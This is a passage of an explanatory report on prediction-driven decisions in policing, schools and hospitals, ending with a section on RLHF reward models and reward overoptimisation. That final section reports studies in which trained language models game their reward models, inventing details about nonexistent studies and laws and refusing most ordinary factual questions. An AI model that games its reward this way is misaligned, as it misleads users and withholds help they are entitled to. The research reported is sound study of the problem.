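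Only the first of these falls was statistically significant. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), two of whom had worked on the original trial, write in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that the estimates are too imprecise to conclude that the software's fall was larger. Some accounts nonetheless treat the result as proof that the software worked better, and CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, describes the difference between the two falls as significant.

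The falls in crime are also less certain than the random design suggests. The maps were assigned at random, but the time officers spent in the boxes was not, and the estimates depend on how crime varied with that time. Officers visited the boxes when they had time to spare, which happens more on quiet days, so the extra patrols could be a result of low crime as well as a cause of it.

Brantingham and colleagues used the same trial to look for racial bias. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Total arrests in each division stayed about the same or fell slightly. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the software's boxes as in the analysts' boxes, but more crime happened in the software's boxes too. Arrests per recorded crime were similar in two divisions. In the third, Foothill, they were lower in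 the software's boxes (8.5%) than in the analysts' boxes (14.9%).

This study is the best evidence that such software doesn't have to increase bias in arrests. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show whether the arrests were already biased. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that analysed PredPol's predictions across many American cities, notes that the company's founders argued only that their software was no worse than human analysts. Brantingham's study also counted arrests but not stops and searches, which are far more common.

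The trial was also badly suited to detecting a feedback loop. The software learned from a year of records, which during the trial included days with both kinds of map. If patrols were slowly distorting the record, the distortion would have affected the software's forecasts on every day, and probably the analysts' as well, so comparing the two kinds of day could not have revealed it.

R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* questions the trial's independence because several of the trial's authors had a financial stake in PredPol. It also reports that a randomised RAND Corporation trial of a different forecasting model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime. The Shreveport result doesn't refute the Los Angeles one, because the software and patrols differed, but together they give little reason to expect a large effect.

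### Chicago's list of people at risk

With federal funding, the Chicago Police Department and the Illinois Institute of Technology built the Strategic Subject List to identify the people at greatest risk from gun violence. Researchers had found that homicide victims are often connected to one another, so someone whose associates have been killed is in much more danger than an average resident. The list was based on this finding, and the plan was to intervene before the people identified were shot or shot someone else.

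Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the first version for RAND. That version estimated a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim from two counts. The first was of people arrested with that person who later became homicide victims. The second was of victims one step further away, who had been arrested with one of the person's co-arrestees. Both counts covered five years and gave recent links more weight.

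On the model's curve, risk rose faster and faster with the number of links. For people with many links, the model gave odds thousands of times those of the general public, which probably reflected the shape of the curve more than real danger. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this an extremal failure. The developers capped the multiple at 500.

The department intended to list the top 20 people in each police district and everyone at the cap, but its staff reviewed the names and made changes. On 26 March 2013 it issued a list of 426 people. Over the next year, three of them became homicide victims. Their homicide rate of 0.7% was about 233 times the rate among residents with no criminal record, but less than twice the 0.4% rate among the 17,754 other people with at least one link to a victim. Chicago had 405 homicides that year, so preventing all three deaths would have reduced the total by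 less than 1%.

The department refused to choose people for the list at random, so Saunders and colleagues could not run a proper experiment. But because its staff had altered the list, many people with scores similar to those of listed people were not on it. The researchers weighted these unlisted people so that, as a group, they closely resembled the listed people in age, criminal history and earlier contact with the police. They then compared what happened to the two groups over a year.

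| Outcome within a year | Estimated ratio, listed people to similar people not listed | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | No |
| Victim of a homicide | 1.04 | No |
| Arrest for homicide | 1.57 | No |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | Yes |
| At least one police contact card | 1.48 | Yes |

The list had no detectable effect on whether people were shot, but people on it were almost three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. Homicides in the city fell after the list came out, but the decline had begun earlier. Saunders and colleagues found falls at least as large when they repeated the analysis as if the list had come out in one of the preceding months.

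Only three people on the list were homicide victims, so the study could easily have missed a modest protective effect. The arrest finding also rests on small numbers, with nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group. Saunders and colleagues couldn't completely remove the difference in risk scores between the groups, although they adjusted for it.

### How a prevention tool became a list for arrests

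The department gave its district commanders names but hardly any instructions about what to do with them. Saunders and colleagues interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts and watched 48 presentations at the meetings where senior officers held them to account. More than two thirds of the presentations didn't mention the list. Senior officers sometimes advised commanders to stop arresting listed people for minor offences and find ways to detain them for longer. One district sent a commander and a representative of a non-profit organisation to warn listed people of their danger and offer services. In most other districts, the programme amounted to telling officers to make contact with the people listed.

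More contact with police doesn't seem to explain the extra arrests for shootings, since almost all of the association remained when Saunders and colleagues took contact into account. Chicago police offered another explanation, that they looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting. If so, the list may have helped to solve some shootings, which Saunders and colleagues recognise as a possible benefit. But the police would have been using a prediction that someone might become a victim as a reason to suspect him.

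The model's design encouraged this use. It used arrest records to identify people at risk, and it didn't separate those who were dangerous from those who were only at risk of being harmed. Later versions explicitly combined the two groups. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the models predicted whether someone would become a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting. A high score therefore didn't show whether someone should be protected or investigated.

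This also made the model's accuracy harder to judge. Its developers reported that 29% of the 400 highest-ranked people on a later version of the list were involved in gun violence within 18 months. If an arrest for a shooting counted as involvement, officers who used the list to find suspects would have raised the model's measured accuracy, even if the list didn't change how the people on it behaved.

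Lum and Isaac describe one of the programme's targets, Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no record of violence. In late 2013 a police commander visited him and warned him not to commit any more crimes. The Verge reported in 2021 that McDaniel had since been shot on two occasions. He blamed the police visits, which he said had made others suspect him of being an informant. His account alone can't establish the cause, but if he was right, the forecast helped cause the violence it was supposed to prevent.

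### The end of the list

The list grew well beyond its first 426 names. Filter's *The Lessons of Chicago’s Disastrous “Crime Prediction” Experiment* reports that one version contained 398,684 people, of whom 16.3% were confirmed gang members, though one commander believed the figure was 95%. According to the Daily Herald, early versions of the formula used gang affiliation and drug arrests, but the developers later removed both. Drug arrests depend heavily on where officers patrol, so those versions had the same weakness as the Oakland records. Chicago Sun-Times' *CPD decommissions ‘Strategic Subject List’* (2020) reports that the inspector general found the department also used the list to target gang members and their associates.

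The inspector general found the risk scores unreliable, the officers poorly trained to use them and the access controls too weak. A summary by Community Resource Hub adds that the programme may have attached harmful consequences to arrests that never led to a conviction. Such an arrest could still raise someone's score, and a higher score could lead to more police attention.

The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019, after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants for it. A spokesman said the decision followed a review by RAND. Results like Chicago's are common outside policing too. In *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that there is slim or inconsistent evidence that deployed risk tools improve people's lives.

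### Where the systems and the rules stand

Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in April 2020, citing the cost. Santa Cruz, California, where the company began, banned predictive policing two months later, and Oakland followed. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, took over some of its staff and technology and sells its own software for planning patrols. The United States has no federal law that specifically governs how local police use crime forecasts, so the rules depend on the city or state.

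Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity. The ban generally does not cover forecasts about places.

Chicago's first list would be hard to classify under this rule. It predicted who would become a victim, while the ban covers predictions of who will offend, and staff reviewed the names before issuing them. Yet the police reportedly used it to look for offenders. A rule based on what a model officially predicts can fail to cover how officers use the prediction.

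Britain has no equivalent ban. Amnesty International reported in February 2025 that almost three quarters of British police forces had used some form of predictive policing, mostly to forecast crime by area. That August the government announced £4 million for work on an interactive map of England and Wales that is meant to show where crime is likely to happen. It wants the map running by 2030.

The Ministry of Justice has also studied whether data can predict who will kill. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, revealed the work in April 2025 through freedom of information requests. Officials had called it the Homicide Prediction Project before renaming it "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment". The documents described data sharing between the ministry and Greater Manchester Police, which Statewatch said included information about victims and about people's mental health. The ministry replied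 that it had used data only on people with at least one conviction, and that the project was purely research into whether it could better assess the risk of serious violence by people on probation.

Homicide is so rare that even a very good score would mostly identify people who will never kill anyone. Suppose one person in 2,000 on probation would commit a homicide in the next year. If a score identified a group with 20 times that risk, 99 of every 100 people in it would still kill nobody. An offer of drug treatment might help those 99, whereas closer surveillance would add to their police records and could raise their scores next time.

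## Schools and hospitals: why high risk does not mean high benefit

Police mostly use risk scores to decide whom to watch, while schools and hospitals mostly use them to decide whom to help. There is rarely enough help for everyone, and a counsellor who spends an hour with one student can't spend it with another. Giving that hour to the student at highest risk can be a mistake, because it may be too little to change that student's outcome.

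### Ranking by risk and ranking by benefit

The benefit of acting is the risk without the action minus the risk with it:

$$b = r_0 - r_1.$$

Suppose a treatment lowers patient X's risk of death from 60% to 58% and patient Y's from 20% to 10%. The benefit is 2 percentage points for X and 10 for Y. If a hospital can treat only one of them and ranks patients by risk, it will treat X, even though Y would benefit five times as much.

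In this report's notation, Raji and colleagues compare the rule of acting when r₀ exceeds a threshold with the rule of acting when r₀ − r₁ does. Their example of the first rule is the VI-SPDAT, a tool that many American localities use to decide who gets housing support. It ranks people by how likely they are to become homeless again within two years without the support, but it doesn't estimate how much the support would lower that probability.

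The two rules agree if the action removes the same share of everyone's risk. A drug that cuts every patient's risk by a quarter lowers a 40% risk by 10 percentage points and an 8% risk by 2, so it is right to treat the patients at highest risk. Ranking by risk picks the wrong people when the share prevented falls faster than the risk rises. X's risk is three times Y's, but the treatment prevents a thirtieth of X's risk and half of Y's.

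Benefit is much harder to estimate than risk, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. Estimating even the average benefit takes an experiment or strong assumptions. The risk without treatment can also be hard to estimate from old records. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital readmission model that predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, because doctors had been sending these patients to intensive care, where they got better treatment. The predictions were accurate for asthma patients under that policy, but a hospital that used them to decide who needed intensive care would have sent those patients home.

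A hospital might still prefer to treat X. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that putting the people at highest risk first reflects the important value of protecting the worst-off, and they ask organisations to choose openly between the rules. An organisation hasn't made that choice if it ranks by risk only because it has bought a risk model.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's education department launched its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012. At the start of each school year, the system estimates the probability that each public-school student in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time. It uses more than 40 facts about the student and the school, including test scores, family income, race and school size. High-school counsellors mainly use the results to sort students entering ninth grade. The department recommends that they begin with the students labelled high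 risk, about 11% of the total, and then look at the 6% labelled moderate risk.

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) compared the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders with whether they graduated on time. Nearly 97% of the students labelled low risk did, against 83% of those at moderate risk and just under 70% of those at high risk. The predictions had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

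The scores consistently underestimated students' chances of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues call this benign, because counsellors need only the order of the scores. But the size of the error differed between groups, which does affect the order. Among students whose real chance of graduating was 80%, white students had scores of about 0.35 and non-white students about 0.6. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would reach the white students first, although both groups needed help equally.

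The system adds an error margin, usually about 0.03, to each score and labels the student high risk if the total is below 0.785. Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to find out whether the labels helped anyone, comparing students just below and just above this threshold. Keys and colleagues similarly compared borrowers on either side of a credit score of 620.

The comparison covered 1,888 students whose totals were within 0.01 of the line, in districts that logged in to the system at least once a year. Labeling students high risk instead of moderate risk raised their graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). The estimated increase from a moderate-risk label instead of a low-risk one was 2.2 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.1).

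These intervals are too wide to distinguish a useful system from a useless one. If the true effect of the high-risk label were 4.8 points, a comparison of this size would reach statistical significance only about three times in ten. Detecting that effect reliably would take roughly four times as many students. An effect of 4.8 points would be about as large as the gap in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) summarises the study as suggesting "weak or null effects", but an effect that large would not be weak. The estimate also applies only to students near the line. A student with a score of 0.3 might gain much more or much less from a counsellor's attention.

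Randomised trials elsewhere have had mixed results. In 2014 the US Department of Education ran a trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 students, and roughly half the schools adopted an early warning system. Perdomo and colleagues report that after a year chronic absence was slightly lower in those schools, but suspensions and low grade averages were unchanged. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) adds that fewer students failed courses. The best result comes from Georgia State University, where a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points in a six-year trial, according to Liu and colleagues. That trial tested the advising and the predictions together, so the advising may account for most of the gain.

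### How much the school alone predicts

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about each student and another only on facts about the student's school and district, such as school size, spending and local incomes. From a test group of about 40,000 students, they selected the 11% that each model rated least likely to graduate. In the group selected with the full model, 61% graduated, compared with 68% in the group selected with the school-level model.

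Suppose help raises any such student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, so helping 11% of them would produce about 360 extra graduates a year, whichever model selected them. The full model's greater accuracy would make no difference, because both models would select plenty of students who might not graduate.

This argument assumes that a student at 39% risk gains no more from help than one at 32%. If help instead prevented a fixed share of dropouts, the full model's group would gain about a fifth more. Perdomo and colleagues found no sign that the effect of a label varied between groups of students, but their data were unlikely to reveal a difference of that size. They also suggest that the school-level group might benefit more, because its students attend more often and have higher test scores, and so may be closer to graduating.

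The school-level model works because Wisconsin's school districts are heavily segregated by income. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools produce 10% of all its dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predictions for whole schools would be a "much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes." A department that knows which schools are in trouble can make classes smaller or repair buildings there, which it would not think to do from a list of individual students. But the school-level model overlooks struggling students in good districts. About 10% of the students in the test group had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the full model, but the school-level model did not flag them. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying the finding to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

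### A harmful model that looks accurate

In Wisconsin, a high-risk label brings a student more attention. But doctors use some medical scores to withhold burdensome or scarce treatment from the patients with the worst outlook. For example, they use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid aggressive treatment that they expect to be futile.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show how such a policy can harm patients while the model behind it appears to succeed. In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live long enough to make them worthwhile. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour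 is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who still get it gain nothing, and the patients who would have gained no longer get it.

The survival figures below are invented, for 100 patients with each kind of tumour:

| Policy | Survivors with slow-growing tumours | Survivors with fast-growing tumours | All survivors | AUC of the model |
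|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70 | 50 | 120 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 70 | 30 | 100 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die under the new policy, yet the AUC rises. The model gives all patients with slow-growing tumours one high score and all patients with fast-growing tumours one low score. With only two scores, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the high score and the share of the dead who had the low score. These shares were 58% and 62.5% before the change. Both are 70% afterwards, because the patients who were predicted to die sooner now do so more often.

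Several common checks would miss the harm:

| Check | Result in the example | Does it reveal the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| AUC on past records | 0.60 | No, because the records come from before the change |
| AUC after the change | 0.70 | No, the model seems to have improved |
| Calibration of the original model after the change | It predicts 50% survival for fast-growing tumours, but 30% survive | It reveals that something has changed |
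| Calibration after refitting the model to new data | It predicts 30%, and 30% survive | No |
| Survival before and after the change | Falls from 60% to 50% | Yes, unless something else changed at the same time |
| Trial in which randomly chosen doctors get the model | 50% survive with the model and 60% without | Yes |

Refitting is the most dangerous of these, because hospitals do it to keep their models accurate. Once a model has been refitted on data from the untreated patients, it predicts their deaths correctly, and the calibration check no longer shows the harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that guidance from American and European drug regulators on monitoring medical AI after deployment is mostly about predictive performance.

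If the same risk model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it can't have helped, according to a proof that covers models with one yes-or-no feature and hospitals that previously treated everyone or no one. Calibration at both times means that no group's outcomes changed, so doctors either treated each group as before or changed its treatment without affecting its outcomes. In a model with many features, several kinds of patient can share a score, and benefits to some could cancel out harm to others.

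A successful model can also appear to perform poorly. Suppose 100 patients have a 40% risk of a heart attack and another 100 have a 10% risk, and nobody gets treatment. Doctors then treat the first group, whose risk falls to 15%. The number of heart attacks falls from 50 to 25, but the AUC drops from 0.70 to about 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now much closer. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it.

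Doctors who act on a model's warnings can make a good model look worse, and van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this could help explain results like the low AUC of Epic's sepsis tool. They offer no evidence that this happened with Epic's tool. Liu and colleagues report that the tool missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients, so a weak model is the simpler explanation.

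The radiotherapy example is invented, though the claim that fast-growing tumours respond better comes from medical research. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations in which harmful models kept or improved their AUC even when treatment effects were not unusually large. The simulations don't show how often this happens in real hospitals, and the checks hospitals usually run would not reveal it.

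### Predicting costs to find the sick

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for extra care. The cancer model predicted the outcome that mattered to its patients, but this algorithm ranked patients by their predicted medical costs.

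Sick people usually cost more, so cost is a plausible stand-in for need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower scores than white patients who were just as sick. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had about a quarter more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its predictions against actual costs would not have revealed the problem.

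Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, and told the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it. One of Wang and colleagues' eight case studies is an Optum product that predicts medical risk.

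Predicting health instead of cost makes the score a better measure of need, but the patients with the greatest need don't necessarily benefit most from extra care. A patient with six chronic illnesses may already see several specialists and gain little from another phone call from a nurse, while the same call might keep a patient with two illnesses out of the hospital.

### The case against predictive optimisation

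Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimization" for systems in which machine learning predicts a person's future and someone uses the prediction to make a decision about them. They argue that such systems should be considered illegitimate until their developers show otherwise, though they don't call for a ban. They ask for more justification when a government runs the system, when the person has no alternative, and when the decision imposes a burden such as detention.

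The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps officials decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. A child can get a high score because of abuse or because the family is poor. Money could solve the poverty, but the score doesn't distinguish between the two causes. The tool also predicts whether officials will place a child in foster care, and a high score leads to an investigation that makes placement more likely.

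In the main reply, Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many decisions, like whether to carry an umbrella, need only a forecast. Their most detailed example is hip and knee replacement. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. Using American Medicare records, they estimate that giving the riskiest 10% of patients' places to eligible patients at lower risk would avert 10,512 futile operations a year. This change would also postpone surgery for 38,533 patients who would have lived.

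Wang and colleagues object that the algorithm would be wrong about nearly four in five of the people it turned away. But when places are limited, someone has to wait in any case, so that error rate is the wrong test. If almost everyone who took the places survived the year, far more operations would be worthwhile than before. Their stronger objection is that Kleinberg and colleagues assume all surviving patients gain equally from the operation, when the riskiest patients might also be in the most pain. If the survivors among them gained about a quarter more relief than the patients who replaced them, the exchange would bring no overall benefit, and we can't rule that out by predicting who will die.

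Another reply is that the alternatives to prediction may be worse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and biased. They also discuss work by Johnson and Zhang, who defend prediction over the fixed eligibility rules that government programmes often use. Those rules tend to be crude, organised groups lobby to be included in them, and officials rarely test whether they work. In practice, a presumption against an algorithm favours whatever it would replace, which may never have been justified either.

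The evidence on human judgement is mixed. Wang and colleagues cite research by Dressel and Farid in which people with little or no experience of criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. This casts doubt on the value of COMPAS, but it doesn't show that judges would do better. New Jersey made an algorithmic risk assessment central to its bail decisions in 2017, and pretrial detention fell sharply, but Liu and colleagues caution that the effects of such tools are hard to separate from those of wider reforms.

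Wang and colleagues suggest several alternatives. A simple formula that people can work out by hand is often about as accurate as machine learning and easier to challenge. A college could hold a lottery among all applicants who meet a minimum standard. Broad categories can also work well, as they did when the United States began distributing COVID-19 vaccines. Age groups captured much of the difference in risk, everyone could see when their turn would come, and officials could put health workers near the front, partly to reward them for the danger they had faced.

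Ranking by benefit has its own difficulties. An American proposal would have given donated kidneys to the patients predicted to gain the most years of life from a transplant. Wang and colleagues report that it failed partly because the predictions were poor, with an AUC of 0.68. Critics also feared that it would discourage people from looking after their kidneys, because patients whose kidneys failed younger would have a better chance of a transplant. The low accuracy was a serious problem, but the incentive seems weak, since few people would risk kidney failure for a better place in the queue.

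The presumption Wang and colleagues want is reasonable where nobody knows how the action affects the people at highest risk, as in child welfare. It is harder to defend where trials have shown that a treatment prevents a similar share of bad outcomes at every level of risk, because a doctor who gives that treatment to the patients at highest risk is relying on trial evidence as well as a prediction.

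### How to evaluate a risk score

Two overlapping groups of researchers, Liu and colleagues and Raji and colleagues, recommend evaluating a risk score as a change in policy, by comparing what happens to people when an organisation starts using the score with what would have happened otherwise. A score can't improve anyone's life unless it changes a decision, so Raji and colleagues want evaluators to measure its effect on decisions separately from the effect of those decisions on outcomes.

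Suppose a dropout score changes what counsellors do for 10% of students, and the change raises those students' chances of graduating by 5 points. The average effect over all students is only half a point. If about 90% of students graduate anyway, a trial that compared only graduation rates would need more than 50,000 students in each group to detect that effect reliably, almost as many as in a whole grade in Wisconsin. A trial of a few hundred students would be enough to show whether counsellors were changing their decisions at all.

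Without that information, evaluators can also misread a failure. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which randomly selected caseworkers could use a tool that recommended job programmes for unemployed people based on estimated benefit. The caseworkers largely ignored it. If such a trial showed no effect on employment, evaluators could not tell from that result whether the recommendations were good.

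The strongest design randomises who sees the score. Evaluators can randomise by case, showing a judge the score for some defendants but not others, or they can randomise the decision-makers, as van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend for doctors. Randomising by case requires fewer decision-makers, but the results can be misleading when staff time is scarce. If a counsellor gives extra hours to students with visible scores by taking those hours from the other students, the trial will overstate the score's benefit because the comparison group has lost help. Randomising whole schools largely avoids this problem but requires more schools.

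When randomisation is impossible, evaluators can compare outcomes before and after the score's introduction, or compare people just above and below a cut-off, as in Wisconsin. The first method can mix the score's effect with the effects of other changes, and the second estimates the effect only for people close to the cut-off. Neither is likely to show whether the people at the very top of an organisation's list gain more than those in the middle. To find that out, the organisation would have to vary who gets help at different levels of risk, ideally at random.

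Raji and colleagues also want organisations to compare improving a score with other ways of spending the money. They cite research suggesting that making help available to more people often does more good than predicting more accurately who needs it. Wisconsin, for example, could compare the cost of maintaining individual scores with the cost of more counsellors in the five schools with the most dropouts.

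Many organisations don't collect the data needed for this kind of evaluation. An evaluator must link each prediction to the decision that followed and to the person's outcome, and these records often belong to different agencies. Raji and colleagues note that New York City publishes extensive information about the accuracy of its pretrial risk tool, but not about how judges' release decisions change with the score.

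## AI systems that optimise a predicted probability

AI developers optimise a predicted probability far more heavily than a hospital that ranks patients by risk. The hospital uses each score once, to make one decision. The developers repeatedly adjust a chatbot, over hundreds of thousands of answers, to raise a predicted probability, usually the probability that a person would prefer the chatbot's answer to another one. The aim is an answer that is true and useful, but people sometimes prefer answers that are neither.

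### How a reward model works

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers collect comparisons. Raters read two answers, A and B, to the same request and pick the better one. From these choices a second AI system, the reward model, learns to give every answer a score r. The standard formula, which Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi set out in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers A:

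$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores give A a 50% chance. A lead of 1 raises it to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 5 to 99.3%.

The developers then train the language model to give answers with a higher r, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Against any fixed alternative, a higher r means a higher predicted probability that the rater prefers the answer. But r, unlike a probability, has no upper limit, so it can be wrong by any amount. Raising an answer's lead in r over the alternative from 5 to 10 adds less than one percentage point to the probability, yet training rewards this as much as raising the lead from 0 to 5, which adds 49 points.

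A reward model can predict the collected comparisons well and still be a poor target. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the model needs to be reliable on the answers that training steers towards, which may be rare in the data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Such a flaw may barely reduce accuracy on ordinary answers, but training a chatbot against this model would reward constant apologising.

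### Choosing the best of n answers

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n selection, which involves no further training. The language model generates n answers to a request, and the reward model scores them to select the highest-scoring one.

Researchers measure how far such a method moves the answers away from the original model's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It compares how likely an answer is after optimisation with how likely it was before, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the new answers. For best-of-n, the calculation is short. Rank all the answers the original model could give from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest). The best of n has rank u with density n uⁿ⁻¹, where a single answer would have density 1, so the distance is the average of ln(n uⁿ⁻¹). The average of ln u among the selected answers is −1/n, which gives

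$$KL = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The distance is about 1.8 for n = 16, 4.5 for n = 256 and 10 for n = 60,000. These values are upper limits, because ties in the scores make the distance smaller.

### How true quality rises and then falls

Researchers need to know the true quality of a great many answers to find out when optimisation stops helping, but human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised a GPT-3 language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

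The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL distance, two formulas fitted the gold score R well, one for best-of-n selection and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here α describes the early gains and β how quickly they turn into losses, and both depend on the proxy and the method. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, a KL distance of 4, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers. At a KL distance of 16, or about 24 million answers, the gold score returns to its starting value. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they then tested it up to n = 60,000.

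Optimisation could reach a higher gold score with larger reward models and more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies predicted little better than chance. A language model five times as large gained less from optimisation, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would only slow the gold score's rise. Gao and colleagues attribute the score's fall mainly to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal failure. For example, if longer answers tended to be better in the reward model's training data, the model might reward length even when answers have become far too long.

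The gold model made exact measurement possible, but it is also the main weakness of the design. A gold model and a proxy with similar architecture may share errors that a person would notice. Human raters also make mistakes that a language model could learn to exploit, and the experiment does not account for these.

The curve also appears with methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem.

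### What newer studies find

The gap between the proxy and true quality persists in models newer than GPT-3. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the pattern remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. Recent experiments differ on whether true quality falls or just stops improving.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured the share of the proxy's gain that the gold score did not match:

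$$1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold score}}{\text{gain in proxy score}}.$$

They trained small models from two families, Qwen and Llama, against reward models built from the same families. By the end of training, this share was between 41% and 66%. The gold score levelled off but hardly fell, which they attribute to a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The gold score fell slightly more in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty.

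They also found that neither reward model checked facts. The Qwen one gave higher scores to confident details, and the Llama one to displays of diligence. Language models trained against the Qwen one invented details about nonexistent studies, towns and laws in 97% to 100% of tests, but they had already done so in 83% and 95% of tests before this training. The Llama reward model had a much larger effect. Before training against it, the two language models left 10% and 21% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. Afterwards they left 67% and 98% unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

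Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion did not become more common, even though neither reward model penalised it. Neither scored such answers much higher either. Failing to penalise a fault therefore seems to do less damage than rewarding it, at least in models of this size.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that using a more accurate reward model often doesn't help. They trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered at once. But the judges that answered at once produced better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons.

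In one run with a trained reasoning judge, the writer's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual scale for such ratings, the version rated 803 would win about 85% of comparisons with the version rated 501. A writer trained with the untrained version of the same judge finished at 542, although that judge agreed with the gold model on only 60% of the fixed pairs, against 83% for the trained one. A judge's performance on fixed cases can therefore be a poor guide to its value in training. The result doesn't show that reasoning is harmful, because the two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, and a follow-up with another gold judge was inconclusive.

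More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They derive a limit on the improvement that M comparisons and a KL distance of K can support, which grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}.$$

Once K reaches log M, the comparisons hold no more information for further optimisation to use. The peaks that Aouad and colleagues measured closely fitted the square root of log M. If the improvement is proportional to that square root, 500 times as many comparisons raise the peak by only about 40%. The fit held even when noise reversed a third of the labels, but they have not yet tested it with human raters or with full training of the language model.

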